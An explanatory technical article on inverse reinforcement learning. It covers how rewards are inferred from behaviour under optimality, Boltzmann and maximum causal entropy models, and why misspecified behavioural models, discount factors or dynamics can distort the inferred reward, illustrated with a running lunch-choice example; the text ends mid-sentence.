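# The optimality assumption in inverse reinforcement learning: changing rewards, bounded reasoning and relaxed constraints

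## How inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each state and action a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer watches a demonstrator, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, and looks for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the formal version of the problem.

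Economists had by then studied nearly the same problem for over a decade under the name of dynamic discrete choice, according to Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers use IRL when a reward is hard to write by hand. A reward for driving, for example, would need exact relative weights for pedestrians, stop signs and everything else a driver cares about (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

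Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are linked. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator acts optimally for a single fixed reward, perhaps with random errors. But people plan only a limited distance ahead, learn as they act and change what they want, so the inferred reward can be wrong even when it predicts their behaviour well.

### Decision processes, policies and returns

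IRL models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a distribution over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

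The discounted return adds up the rewards along the way and counts later ones for less:

$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return of a demonstrator who starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The Q-function is the expected return of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

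An optimal policy has the highest expected return of any policy, and $Q^\star$ and $V^\star$ are its Q-function and value.

A small decision process illustrates most of what follows. Someone buys lunch every working day, either at a stall in the park (P) or at a canteen (C). Over 100 days, an observer counts 70 lunches at the stall and 30 at the canteen. The observer wants to infer $D = r(P) - r(C)$, how much more the person likes the stall. Today's lunch does not affect tomorrow's options, so the future part of $Q$ is the same for both actions and $Q(P) - Q(C) = D$.

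### Three behavioural models

A behavioural model is the observer's assumption about how a reward function produces a policy. Most IRL algorithms use one of three models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy. Skalse and Abate (2024) call these the standard models in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Under the optimality assumption, the demonstrator's policy does at least as well as every alternative. Ng and Russell turned this into a list of inequalities for the case where the reward depends only on the state. Label the actions so that the demonstrator takes $a_1$ everywhere, let $R$ be the column of rewards, one per state, and let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

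$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the sign means that every entry is at least zero. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is just $V^\pi$, the list of returns from each state for someone who keeps taking $a_1$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives the reasoning. The reward for being in the present state is the same whatever the demonstrator does next, so an action can be better only by leading to better states, and the inequality compares the average value of where $a_1$ leads with the average value of where $a$ leads. All the conditions are linear in $R$, so a standard linear programming solver can search for rewards that meet them.

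Strict optimality implies, oddly, that the two lunch options are equally good. An optimal person never picks the worse option, and this person picked both, so $D = 0$. A split of 99 to 1 would give the same result. If the person had gone to the stall on all 100 days, optimality would give $D \geq 0$, which means the stall is at least as good but doesn't show by how much.

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes. Every action has some chance, and the chance rises exponentially with the action's value:

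$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^\star(s,a'))}.$$

The number $\beta$, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the policy approaches an optimal one. Taking logarithms turns the formula round, so that choice frequencies give differences in value:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = \beta\,\big(Q^\star(s,a) - Q^\star(s,a')\big).$$

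For the lunches, $\beta = 1$ gives $D = \ln(70/30) = 0.85$, with a standard error of about 0.22 because a hundred days is a small sample. The choice of $\beta$ affects the estimate more. The same data give 0.42 with $\beta = 2$ and 1.69 with $\beta = 0.5$, because the frequencies determine only the product $\beta D$.

Maximum causal entropy builds the randomness into the demonstrator's aim. Entropy, $H$, measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions, and the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for spreading it:

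$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big].$$

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains the entropy bonus as a way to treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so no set of demonstrations is impossible under the model. "Causal" means that the entropy at each step depends only on what the demonstrator knows by then. The entropy of whole trajectories would also include the environment's randomness, and a demonstrator who maximised it would seek out risky actions for their own sake.

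The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form with $1/\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, but with a "soft" Q-function in place of $Q^\star$:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\; \alpha \ln \sum_{a'} \exp\big(Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha\big).$$

A Boltzmann demonstrator values each action as if all later choices will be perfect, whereas a maximum causal entropy demonstrator allows for randomness in those choices. The lunch example involves only one choice, so with $\alpha = 1$ the answer is again 0.85. The models differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose the person must first choose between two streets, one with a single stall and one with three, and all four stalls are equally good. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and no discounting, a Boltzmann demonstrator takes each street half the time, so the lone stall gets half the visits and each of the others gets a sixth. A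 maximum causal entropy demonstrator takes the street with three stalls three-quarters of the time and visits all four stalls equally. Rawat and Rust use the term "label bias" for the Boltzmann pattern, in which paths with fewer branches get more probability even though their rewards are the same.

People may not behave in either of these ways. Skalse and Abate offer a modest defence of the entropy bonus, using a choice of trains as an example. A route with several connections may be slightly faster if every connection works but much slower if one fails, so a person with limited ability to plan may well take the direct train. The bonus roughly captures this preference for plans that still work when a step goes wrong.

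In practice, the observer starts with a guess at the reward, computes the policy that the model predicts for it, compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrator's, and raises the reward of whatever the demonstrator does more often than predicted. With $D = 0$, the model predicts 50% of lunches at the stall. The recorded share is 70%, so the observer raises $D$ until the predicted share is also 70%, which happens at $D = 0.85$.

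Economists reach the same formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In their models the person always picks the best option, but each option's value includes a daily taste or circumstance that the observer cannot see, such as rain or a friend at the canteen. If these hidden extras follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the observer cannot distinguish the choices from those of the maximum causal entropy model. The estimate of $D$ is therefore 0.85 whether the person's 30 canteen meals were mistakes or had good reasons behind them.

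### Why many rewards fit one policy

Even if the observer has the right behavioural model and knows the policy exactly, the reward is still uncertain, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) stress for optimal behaviour in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. This is partly because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so a policy supplies one number fewer per state than a reward function needs. The lunch record supplies one number, 0.70, but there are two unknown rewards.

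What the data do determine is the feasible reward set: all reward functions compatible with the observed behaviour under the stated assumptions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write it compactly for an optimal demonstrator. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Expected return is then proportional to the sum of $r(s,a)\, d^\pi(s,a)$, and with $d_E$ for the demonstrator the feasible set contains every $r$ such that

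$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big(d_E(s,a) - d^\pi(s,a)\big) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi.$$

Each alternative policy adds one linear inequality that the reward must satisfy. A policy's suboptimality gap is the expected reward it loses compared with the best policy. The demonstrator's gap is zero under every reward that satisfies all of these inequalities.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) also defines feasible sets for the other behavioural models. If $r(C)$ is plotted on one axis and $r(P)$ on the other, the feasible rewards in the lunch example form the line $r(P) = r(C)$ under optimality and the parallel line $r(P) = r(C) + 0.85$ under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$. Each assumption therefore leaves infinitely many rewards that fit the same 100 days of data, but no reward fits the data under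 both.

Some of the ambiguity is trivial. Adding the same constant to every reward in a process that never ends does not change how policies compare, so the example uses the difference $D$ and leaves the two individual reward levels undetermined. Multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best. An observer can fix the scale by assuming the Boltzmann model and a value for $\beta$, but the scale then depends on the assumed value.

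If every state and action earns the same reward, such as zero, then every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. A constant reward therefore satisfies Ng and Russell's inequalities for any behaviour, and a solver that accepts any reward in the feasible set may return a constant one.

Then there is potential shaping. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and change the reward of a step from $s$ to $s'$ to

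$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The added terms cancel along any path, apart from $-\Phi(s_0)$ at the start, which is the same for every policy. Suppose the path to the park stall goes through a gate, and let $\Phi$ be 10 at the gate and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Arriving at the gate then adds 9 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 10, which discounts to 9, so the two cancel. An observer therefore cannot tell from the person's walks whether their reward includes these gate terms.

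How much ambiguity is left depends on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, with $\beta$ or $\alpha$ known, fix the reward up to potential shaping and one further change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. All the rewards that remain rank every policy in the same order. Assuming optimality leaves far more ambiguity. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), describes the changes that preserve optimal policies. These changes can give each state any new value and then set the rewards freely, provided that the same actions remain best. If someone goes to the stall every day, we can infer that the stall is best, but not whether the canteen beats skipping lunch, or by how much.

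The ambiguity left by the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models is harmless while the environment stays the same, because all the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour. It matters when the observer uses the reward in a different setting. With a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty for leaving the gate in the example above shrinks to 5, so each pass through the gate is worth a net 4, and a machine planning with that reward may go out of its way to walk through gates. Skalse and Abate show that if the transition probabilities differ at all between the two settings, or if the discount factor differs in any setting where actions matter, the feasible set contains rewards that are as far apart as their distance measure allows. However, Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can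 determine the reward up to a constant, provided the demonstrator follows the entropy model.

Without such data, the observer has to choose among the feasible rewards. Ng and Russell suggested the reward that gives the widest margin between the best action and the next best, with a penalty on large rewards so that only a few states have nonzero rewards. Economists often assume they know the reward of one action in each state. For instance, setting $r(C) = 0$ gives $r(P) = 0.85$. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even if they fit the data perfectly. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average over the feasible set, but find that even equal weighting needs care, because giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. Each of these rules yields a single answer that depends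 partly on the observer's choices.

### What the optimality assumption includes

"Optimal" sounds like a claim about mistakes only. In IRL it carries several other claims, and an observer who adopts it accepts all of them:

- One reward function holds for the whole period of observation. The count of 70 lunches in 100 ignores the order of the days, which is safe only if the person's tastes stayed put.
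- The demonstrator turns reward into action in the same way throughout, so that one policy describes the first day and the last.
- The demonstrator plans fully. $Q^\star$ takes in every later consequence of an action and assumes the best choice at every later step.
- The observer knows the demonstrator's beliefs and discount factor. Usually this means assuming that the demonstrator believes the true transition probabilities, which economists call rational expectations, and weighs the future with a factor that the observer picks in advance.

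Full planning is hard even for computers, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Rawat and Rust argue that people are not perfect optimisers, since a chess program can beat every human player. They add that relatively little work has been done on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents. Skalse and Abate cite many behavioural studies in which people's discounting fits a hyperbolic curve better than the exponential $\gamma^t$. People are also often sensitive to risk, while a demonstrator who maximises expected return is indifferent to it.

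Boltzmann rationality relaxes little of the optimality assumption. Its formula contains $Q^\star$, so the demonstrator still computes the exact long-run value of every option, with correct beliefs and a fixed reward, and errs only when choosing. Maximum causal entropy changes the calculation to account for randomness in later choices but keeps the other assumptions. Neither model fits a person who consistently misjudges the options in the same direction.

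### Copying someone and learning what they want

How much a wrong reward matters depends on what it is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between imitation, where the reward is only a means of getting a machine to behave as the demonstrator does, and learning the demonstrator's actual preferences.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) prove in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm learns to perform close to the expert's level, measured by the expert's true reward, even though it may never recover that reward. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, distance and comfort. Any policy that collects the same expected amount of each feature as the expert must then earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are, so a machine can match the expert's performance while using the wrong weights.

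That guarantee holds for the environment in which the demonstrations were given. Rawat and Rust recount an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant that had learned to walk by imitation. When the experimenters disabled two of its legs, it failed completely, while an ant trained with a method designed to separate the reward from the environment found a way to crawl.

Mistakes matter more when the goal is to learn what someone wants, because the reward itself is the answer. A machine that copies the lunch record can order from the stall 70% of the time without a value for $D$. But if the stall moves, the extra walk might lower its value to the person by 0.5 on the same scale. If $D$ is 0.85, the stall is still better by 0.35. An assistant that assumes strict optimality will infer that $D$ is 0, conclude that the canteen is better by 0.5, and send the person to the wrong place every day.

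## How small errors about behaviour become large errors in the reward

No behavioural model describes a person exactly, so an observer needs to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that this is often not guaranteed. Under stronger assumptions, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that it is, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The papers differ mainly in how they measure error in the reward and which rewards they allow.

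### What robustness means

In Skalse and Abate's setup, the observer assumes a behavioural model $f$, which turns each reward into a policy. The demonstrator has a true reward $R^\star$ and acts on it according to another model, $g$, so the observer sees the policy $g(R^\star)$. The observer then looks for a reward that would produce this policy under $f$, and settles on some $R_h$ with

$$f(R_h) = g(R^\star).$$

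If $f$ and $g$ differ, $f$ is misspecified. The observer knows the policy exactly, as if from unlimited observations, so there is no sampling error.

Suppose the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$. The person chooses that way on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth goes to the stall out of habit. If they go to the stall on 70% of all days, they pick it on two-thirds of the days when they actually choose, so the true $D$ is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, but the observer infers 0.85.

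To say whether such an error is acceptable, we need a distance $d$ between rewards and a tolerance $\epsilon$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

- Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the distance $d(R_1, R_2)$ is at most $\epsilon$. Whatever the demonstrator wants, the inferred reward is then within $\epsilon$ of it.
- Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the distance is also at most $\epsilon$. The observer would therefore come just as close if $f$ were correct.
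- Every policy that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too, so the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under the assumed model.
- $f$ and $g$ are different, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

This definition is strict because a single pair of rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart is enough for $f$ to fail, however unlikely those rewards are.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

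Euclidean distance, the obvious measure of the difference between two rewards, can overstate or understate how much they disagree about which policies are better. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the rewards. A person who gives the stall 100 and the canteen 0 is 99 away from a person who gives them 1 and 0, although both rank every policy the same way. Two people who want opposite things can be only 0.014 apart, if one gives the stall 0.01 and the canteen 0 and the other gives them 0 and 0.01.

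Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC, which removes the differences that don't matter before it compares anything:

1. Take all the rewards that differ from $R$ only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Keep the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, which removes the scale. Call the result $s(R)$. A constant reward has length zero after the first step and stays at zero.
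3. Do the same for the other reward, and halve the Euclidean distance between the results:

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s(R_1) - s(R_2)\rVert_2 .$$

In the lunch example, the first step subtracts the average and leaves $D/2$ for the stall and $-D/2$ for the canteen. The second step turns these into 0.71 and −0.71 for every positive $D$, and into −0.71 and 0.71 for every negative $D$. Two people who prefer the stall are therefore at distance 0, while someone who prefers the stall and someone who prefers the canteen are at distance 1. An indifferent person is at distance 0.5 from either.

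Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards. That is a little loose, because under their definition 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two rewards at right angles are 0.71 apart. But 0.5 is exactly the distance between a constant reward, which ranks all policies equally, and any reward that ranks some policies above others.

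The justification for STARC is its link to losses. Suppose a machine moves from one policy to another that $R_2$ ranks at least as high. The most it can lose under $R_1$ is small if STARC puts $R_1$ and $R_2$ close together, and large if it puts them far apart. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors. The loss is measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies under $R_1$.

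### Errors that do little harm

For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, Skalse and Abate describe exactly which errors are tolerable. The model $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ if and only if $g(R) = f(t(R))$ for some rule $t$ that changes no reward by more than $\epsilon$. The demonstrator must therefore behave just as $f$ predicts for someone with a slightly different reward. The observer then infers that other reward, which is within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

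The simplest error is a wrong $\beta$. If the person's $\beta$ is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred reward is twice the true one. STARC ignores scale, so the estimates of 0.42, 0.85 and 1.69 from the previous section all count as the same answer. A wrong entropy weight $\alpha$ also changes only the scale. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that a wrong value of $\beta$ or $\alpha$ is the only kind of error under which either model always recovers the full ranking of policies.

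A wrong $\beta$ is harmless only if the observer uses the inferred reward on its own and the error is the same in every state. If the stall moves and the extra walk subtracts 0.5 from its reward, the stall is still the better choice when its advantage was estimated at 0.85, but the canteen is better when the estimate was 0.42. Someone who chooses carefully at work and carelessly at lunch has no single $\beta$, so the observer's mistake does more than rescale the reward.

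An observer who needs only the best policy, not the whole ranking, can tolerate much more error about behaviour. The 2023 paper shows that the Boltzmann model gives the right optimal policies exactly when, in every state, the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. How an action's probability depends on its value doesn't otherwise matter. The person with the stall habit doesn't meet this condition. If they prefer the canteen by 0.1, they still eat at the stall on 52.75% of days, and the observer concludes that they prefer the stall by 0.11.

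A maximum causal entropy demonstrator can fail it too. If the lone stall in the previous section's two-street example is 0.5 better than each of the three stalls on the other street, this demonstrator still enters the street with three stalls 65% of the time, because that street offers more choice. A Boltzmann observer infers that the best stall on that street is 0.60 better than the lone stall.

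The strict optimality model does worst, and fails even when the demonstrator is optimal. Someone who always picks the stall may value the stall, the canteen and skipping lunch at 2, 1 and 0, or at 2, 0 and 1. These two rewards are 0.5 apart, and other pairs that share a best option are almost 0.87 apart. The optimality model therefore breaks the second condition whenever $\epsilon$ is small, so it is not robust to any $g$. The only exception is a choice between two lunches, where the best option determines the ranking.

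The problem remains even if the inferred reward only has to give the right optimal policies. Under strict optimality, each set of best actions corresponds to a different set of optimal policies, so the observer interprets every departure from optimal behaviour as a different preference.

### Small changes in the policy

Suppose the observer knows that, for every reward, the policy predicted by the assumed model is within some small distance $\delta$ of the demonstrator's actual policy. Skalse and Abate show that this is enough to infer an $\epsilon$-accurate reward if and only if rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart always lead to policies more than $\delta$ apart under the model. If two rewards more than $\epsilon$ apart led to policies within $\delta$ of each other, a demonstrator could behave under each reward as the model predicts for the other. The demonstrator would stay within $\delta$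 of the model, but the observer would mistake each reward for the other.

No continuous model passes this test for any $\delta$ above 0 and any $\epsilon$ below 1. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous.

In the lunch example with $\beta = 1$, a person with $D = 0.01$ goes to the stall on 50.25% of days, and a person with $D = -0.01$ goes on 49.75%. The policies differ by half a percentage point, but the two people rank the options in opposite orders, so their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1. If we move both values of $D$ closer to zero, the policies get closer but the distance stays at 1. Even an observer with a perfect model would need about 160,000 lunches, or some 640 years of working days, for a share of 50.25% to stand two standard errors above an even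 split.

Requiring a minimum strength of preference would help prevent these errors. If the observer knew that $D$ was either at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, the model would predict a stall share of at least 62% or at most 38%, and an error of a few percentage points could not turn one into the other. Skalse and Abate show that requiring a minimum Euclidean length for the reward does not help, because potential shaping can make a reward longer without affecting behaviour. Adding 10 to both options in the lunch example does this.

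### Errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

Programmers often choose the discount factor $\gamma$ by convention, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong $\gamma$ can lead to the wrong optimal policies, but supposed that a nearly correct one would give nearly correct results. In 2024 they showed that this isn't guaranteed. If potential shaping leaves a model's predictions unchanged, as it does for all three standard models, then any error in $\gamma$ rules out $\epsilon$-robustness for every $\epsilon$ below 0.5. The only other requirement is that actions sometimes affect what happens next. They left open whether hyperbolic discounting has the same weakness.

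Skalse and Abate explain the result with a three-state environment. Here, the states are the office, the park gate and the stall. The person can walk straight to the stall or go through the gate. Their true reward is 1 for reaching the gate and 0 for everything else, so with $\beta = 1$ they go through the gate 73% of the time. Their discount factor is 0.91, but the observer assumes 0.90.

Another possible reward function gives 181 for reaching the gate, −200 for the walk from the gate to the stall, and 0 for the direct route. With the observer's discount factor, the gate route is worth $181 - 0.90 \times 200 = 1$. This predicts the 73% exactly, so the observer may well accept it. With the person's own discount factor, the gate route is worth $181 - 0.91 \times 200 = -1$, so the same reward function favours the direct route, reversing the preference. If the observer's error in $\gamma$ were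 only 0.001, rewards of 1,801 and −2,000 would have the same effect.

The figure of 0.5 comes from the general proof. For at least one of the two discount factors, some reward and its exact opposite lead to the same policy. An observer who sees that policy has to give one answer, and no answer is closer than 0.5 to both rewards. Only the constant reward is exactly 0.5 from both.

A similar argument applies to the transition probabilities if the reward can depend on where an action leads. Suppose the stall is open on 91% of days, but the observer thinks it is 90%. The person values the trip to the park at 1 whether the stall is open or shut, and values the canteen at 0. The observer could infer a reward of −19 for finding the stall open and 181 for finding it shut, because these average 1 at 90%. This reward wrongly implies that the person would prefer to find the stall shut. At the true 91%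 it averages −1, which makes the trip worse than the canteen.

### Do the worst cases matter?

The perturbation result looks less alarming when we consider how much reward the mistake loses. If an assistant always sends someone with $D = 0.01$ to the canteen, that person loses 0.01 per lunch. STARC puts the error at its maximum because the assistant has lost the whole gap between the best and worst policies, even though that gap is tiny. In the longer of their 2024 papers, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the simplest version of the proof only causes trouble for rewards close to a constant, and that such rewards may be unlikely.

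The person at the gate has a clear preference, worth 1, and the inferred reward reverses it, so the errors in $\gamma$ and the dynamics can't be dismissed as cases of near-indifference. These examples are doubtful because the inferred rewards are strange. An observer who chose the smallest reward that fits, measured by the sum of squares, would infer 0.36 for reaching the gate, 0.32 for the walk from there to the stall and −0.36 for the direct route. At the true discount factor, that reward makes the gate route better by 1.003 instead of the correct 1. The same error in $\gamma$ can therefore reverse the preference or change it by 0.3%, depending on how the observer chooses among the rewards that fit.

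Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward could remove some of their negative results. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, a wrong $\gamma$ has no effect on which policies are optimal. More generally, suppose the true reward very probably belongs to some set, such as the simple rewards, and the algorithm picks from that set whenever it can. If the model is $\epsilon$-robust within the set, the inferred reward is accurate with the same high probability. But the observer must know something about the demonstrator's reward before seeing any behaviour, and the guarantee no longer holds if that assumption is wrong.

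### Guarantees under stronger assumptions

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by parameters $\theta$, and their observer picks the parameters that make the demonstrations most likely. They measure the error in the behavioural model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes the logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its probability under the model, and averages it over the demonstrator's actions. It is zero when the model matches the demonstrator's true policy.

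Hong and colleagues too have a negative result. If actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any dataset and any limit on the divergence there is a demonstrator within that limit for whom the squared error in $\theta$ is more than half the largest possible. They construct one by taking the model's policy and sharply raising the probability of the recorded actions, in windows so narrow that the policy as a whole hardly changes. They consider this unlikely in practice, since the demonstrator's bias would have to fall on exactly the actions in the data.

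Their main result is positive. Write $\pi^\star$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\tilde\pi$ for the model's, both under the true parameters $\theta^\star$, and $\tilde\theta$ for the observer's estimate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^\star \rVert_2^2 \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where the average on the right is over the states that the demonstrator visits. This requires a unique best-fitting reward and a condition called strong log-concavity: as $\theta$ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least $c$. With plenty of data, the reasoning is short. The true parameters fit the data worse than the best-fitting ones by at most the divergence, and if the curve is steep enough, a small loss of fit means a small distance.

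In the lunch example, suppose the model predicts that a person whose true $D$ is 0.85 will go to the stall on 70% of days, but the person actually goes on 65%. The observer then infers a $D$ of $\ln(65/35) = 0.62$, an error of 0.23. The divergence is 0.0058. If $D$ must lie between −1 and 1, $c$ is 0.197 and the bound allows an error of 0.24. If $D$ can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, $c$ drops to 0.0066 and the bound allows an error of 1.3, which is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

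This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's result because Hong and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which counts mistaking $D = 0.01$ for $D = -0.01$ as an error of just 0.02. Their assumptions also exclude the strange rewards at the gate, because potential shaping can change those rewards by any amount without changing the predicted policy. The curve is therefore flat in that direction, and no positive $c$ exists.

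Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward, and that it is unclear when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple example where this condition fails. In a grid of nine squares, moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. For the discount factor, with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$, the limit is

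$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^\star)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^\star|.$$

With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit on the divergence is 4.4. The divergence is only slightly higher, at 4.5, when a person picks the stall 99% of the time and the model predicts they will pick it 1% of the time. The limit is too loose to be reassuring in this case, so the experiments matter more.

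In one set of experiments, a simulated demonstrator crossed a grid towards a goal worth 3, past lava and a safer stopping point worth 1, while 30% of moves went astray. The demonstrator either underestimated how often this happened or cared too little about the future. In both cases, a small divergence between the observer's model and the demonstrator's behaviour came with a small error in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers shifted its model from near-optimal play towards how these people played.

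This is good evidence that better models of people give better rewards. It agrees with the simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), where wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage than the demonstrator's biases. But each of Hong and colleagues' experiments inferred a single number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. An observer with one number to adjust can't offset 181 in one place with −200 in another, so the experiments don't test the kind of error that Skalse and Abate describe.

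*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that extends to new environments. An observer chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, to reduce the ambiguity that any single environment leaves. The expert follows a maximum causal entropy policy, and the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In most of the paper, the expert's policy fits the true reward exactly. In an appendix, it only has to fit a reward close to the true one, provided that reward is the same in every available environment.

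A machine that plans with the inferred reward then loses at most a constant factor times the sum of an estimation error and the expert's suboptimality gap in the environment where that gap is largest. The estimation error shrinks with more demonstrations, but more data cannot remove the expert's gap, so the inferred reward transfers about as well as the expert does.

In the special case of a wrong inverse temperature, the expert's gap grows at most with the square of the relative error, so the upper bound for a 20% error is four times that for a 10% error. The error matters here, unlike under STARC, because the machine also follows a maximum causal entropy policy, so the scale of the reward determines how randomly it acts.

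The guarantee covers the same kind of error that Skalse and Abate found tolerable, where a slightly different reward explains the behaviour. But "nearby" here means very close. The permitted distance shrinks as the inverse temperature rises, and roughly with the square of the number of steps. At the settings in Villin and colleagues' experiments, an inverse temperature of 20 and 100 steps, it is about five millionths, on a scale where the vector of reward parameters has a length of at most 1.

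Many ordinary mistakes also cannot be explained in every situation by a single reward close to the true one. Someone who wrongly believes that a food stall closes when it rains behaves like someone who dislikes going there in the rain. An observer who sees only where they eat lunch cannot tell them apart. But if the owner posts the opening hours, the person with the false belief will start going on rainy days, while the other will still stay away.

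## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Behaviour alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Every reward function fits every policy if the observer pairs it with a suitable way of deciding. An algorithm for people who may not choose optimally could try to fit the reward and the way of deciding together, so that habits and false beliefs don't distort the reward, but many different pairs would fit the behaviour equally well.

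### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. It includes the person's beliefs, biases and mental limits. In the notation of the previous section it is the demonstrator's own model $g$, so a person with reward $R$ follows the policy $g(R)$. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly, in every state, and looks for a planner and a reward that are compatible with it:

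$$g(R) = \pi.$$

Suppose it rained on 30 of the 100 days in the lunch record, and the person ate at the canteen on exactly those days. A dislike of rain would explain this, and so would the false belief about opening hours from the previous section.

Much stranger rewards fit too. Suppose the person only wants to skip lunch, and their planner is "go to the stall when it's dry and to the canteen when it's wet, whatever the reward". This pair predicts all 100 lunches. The planner predicts the same lunches when paired with any other reward, which proves the theorem.

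A Bayesian observer, who weighs explanations by their probability, has the same problem. The probability of the behaviour under a given reward is

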